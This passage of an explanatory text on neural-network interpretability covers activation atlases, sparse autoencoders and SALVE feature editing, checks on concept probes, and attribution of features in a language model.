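Activation atlases give an overview of a whole layer. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million ImageNet photographs through Inception-V1 and recorded the activity of all channels at one random position in each. They arranged these records on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, divided the plane into a grid and averaged the records in each square. They then used activation maximisation to produce an image for each average. In the atlas of a middle layer, images of animal heads gradually give way to fur, then legs, then bare ground and water.

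Each square also has a label for the class it supports most. To find that class, the researchers multiplied activations by the derivatives of the class scores, as in Grad-CAM but without averaging the derivatives over positions. The labels show what a pattern tends to support across many photographs, so an atlas does not explain the decision about any single photograph.

An atlas can still reveal a confusion that nobody thought to look for. Carter and colleagues compared the squares for "grey whale" and "great white shark" and found one that supported the shark label but looked like a baseball. The network seemed to use the same pattern for red stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark".

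The researchers tested ten pasted pictures for each such comparison on 1,000 photographs. The model assigned about two in five photographs to the intended class, or one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size for the picture. An optimised patch would be more reliable, but people designed these pictures from what they saw in the atlas, so the pictures' success supports that interpretation of the atlas images.

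Like other dataset-based methods, atlases are limited by the photographs used to make them. Averaging can also hide features if the squares are too large. The layout changes with the settings, which makes it hard to compare two networks.

### Sparse autoencoders and SALVE

CRP usually treats each channel as one concept, but a channel can respond to several unrelated things, and several channels can share one concept. A sparse autoencoder looks for better units. It is a small network that converts a layer's activations A into a list of features Z and then reconstructs the activations, Â, from that list. Training minimises

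‖A − Â‖² + λ‖Z‖₁

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the features, so that only a few are active for any input.

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) uses unit visualisation and heatmaps to interpret the features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder was trained on a late layer of ResNet-18, using Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished classes. Activation maximisation for one feature produced round shapes with the texture of a golf ball. To locate features in a photograph, Flovik uses Grad-FAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that replaces the class score with the feature's value. Grad-FAM keeps absolute values, so a bright region may have either raised or lowered the feature's value.

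He then tested the features by editing the network. For a chosen feature, he multiplied each final-layer weight by

max(0, 1 − α|c|)

where c is the feature's contribution to the activation which that weight multiplies, and α is the strength of the edit. If a feature in the example network corresponded exactly to channel A, α = 0.5 would halve A's weight and lower the score from 8 to 5.5 − 3 = 2.5. The score would reach zero at α = 8/11, or about 0.73. Flovik uses this threshold to measure how strongly a prediction depends on a feature.

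Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero but hardly affected the other classes. Both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps activated a "tower" feature, but suppressing it lowered accuracy only for the pumps. Other features were apparently enough for the network to recognise churches, which a picture of the "tower" feature could not have shown.

The edits support the claim that a feature matters more strongly than the claim that it is the network's natural unit. Ten autoencoders trained from different starting points learned different sets of features, yet suppressing the main feature for a class had nearly the same effect each time. ROME, an editing method that needs only one example image and no autoencoder, also removed a class with little damage to the others. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, more features were shared between classes (one responded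 to babies, boys and girls), and strong edits did more damage to other classes.

### Checking one view against another

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show why it helps to look at the same feature in several ways. They studied concept directions, which are combinations of a layer's activations that a simple classifier learns from images with and without a concept. These classifiers averaged 81 per cent accuracy across 148 concepts. Classifiers trained with no examples of the concept, using instead images that the first classifiers had wrongly labelled as containing it, still reached 74 per cent. Much of the accuracy therefore probably came from things that appear alongside the concept.

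For "car", top-activating images and activation maximisation both revealed some of these, such as roads and vegetation. For "building", heatmaps showed that the direction often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps as a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors. The other two views did not readily show this cue. For example, a synthetic image of a building with some sky would not have raised suspicion.

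### The same two roles in language models

Sparse autoencoders have been most common in work on language models, where researchers also need both feature descriptions and attribution. They usually describe a feature with the passages of text that activate it most strongly, because text can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixels can. Like top-activating images, these passages may not represent the feature's weaker responses. Researchers then use attribution to trace which features contributed to the output on a particular prompt.

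In 2025, researchers at Anthropic combined the two approaches on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features learned by a network similar to a sparse autoencoder. The model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers used attribution to trace a path from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento.
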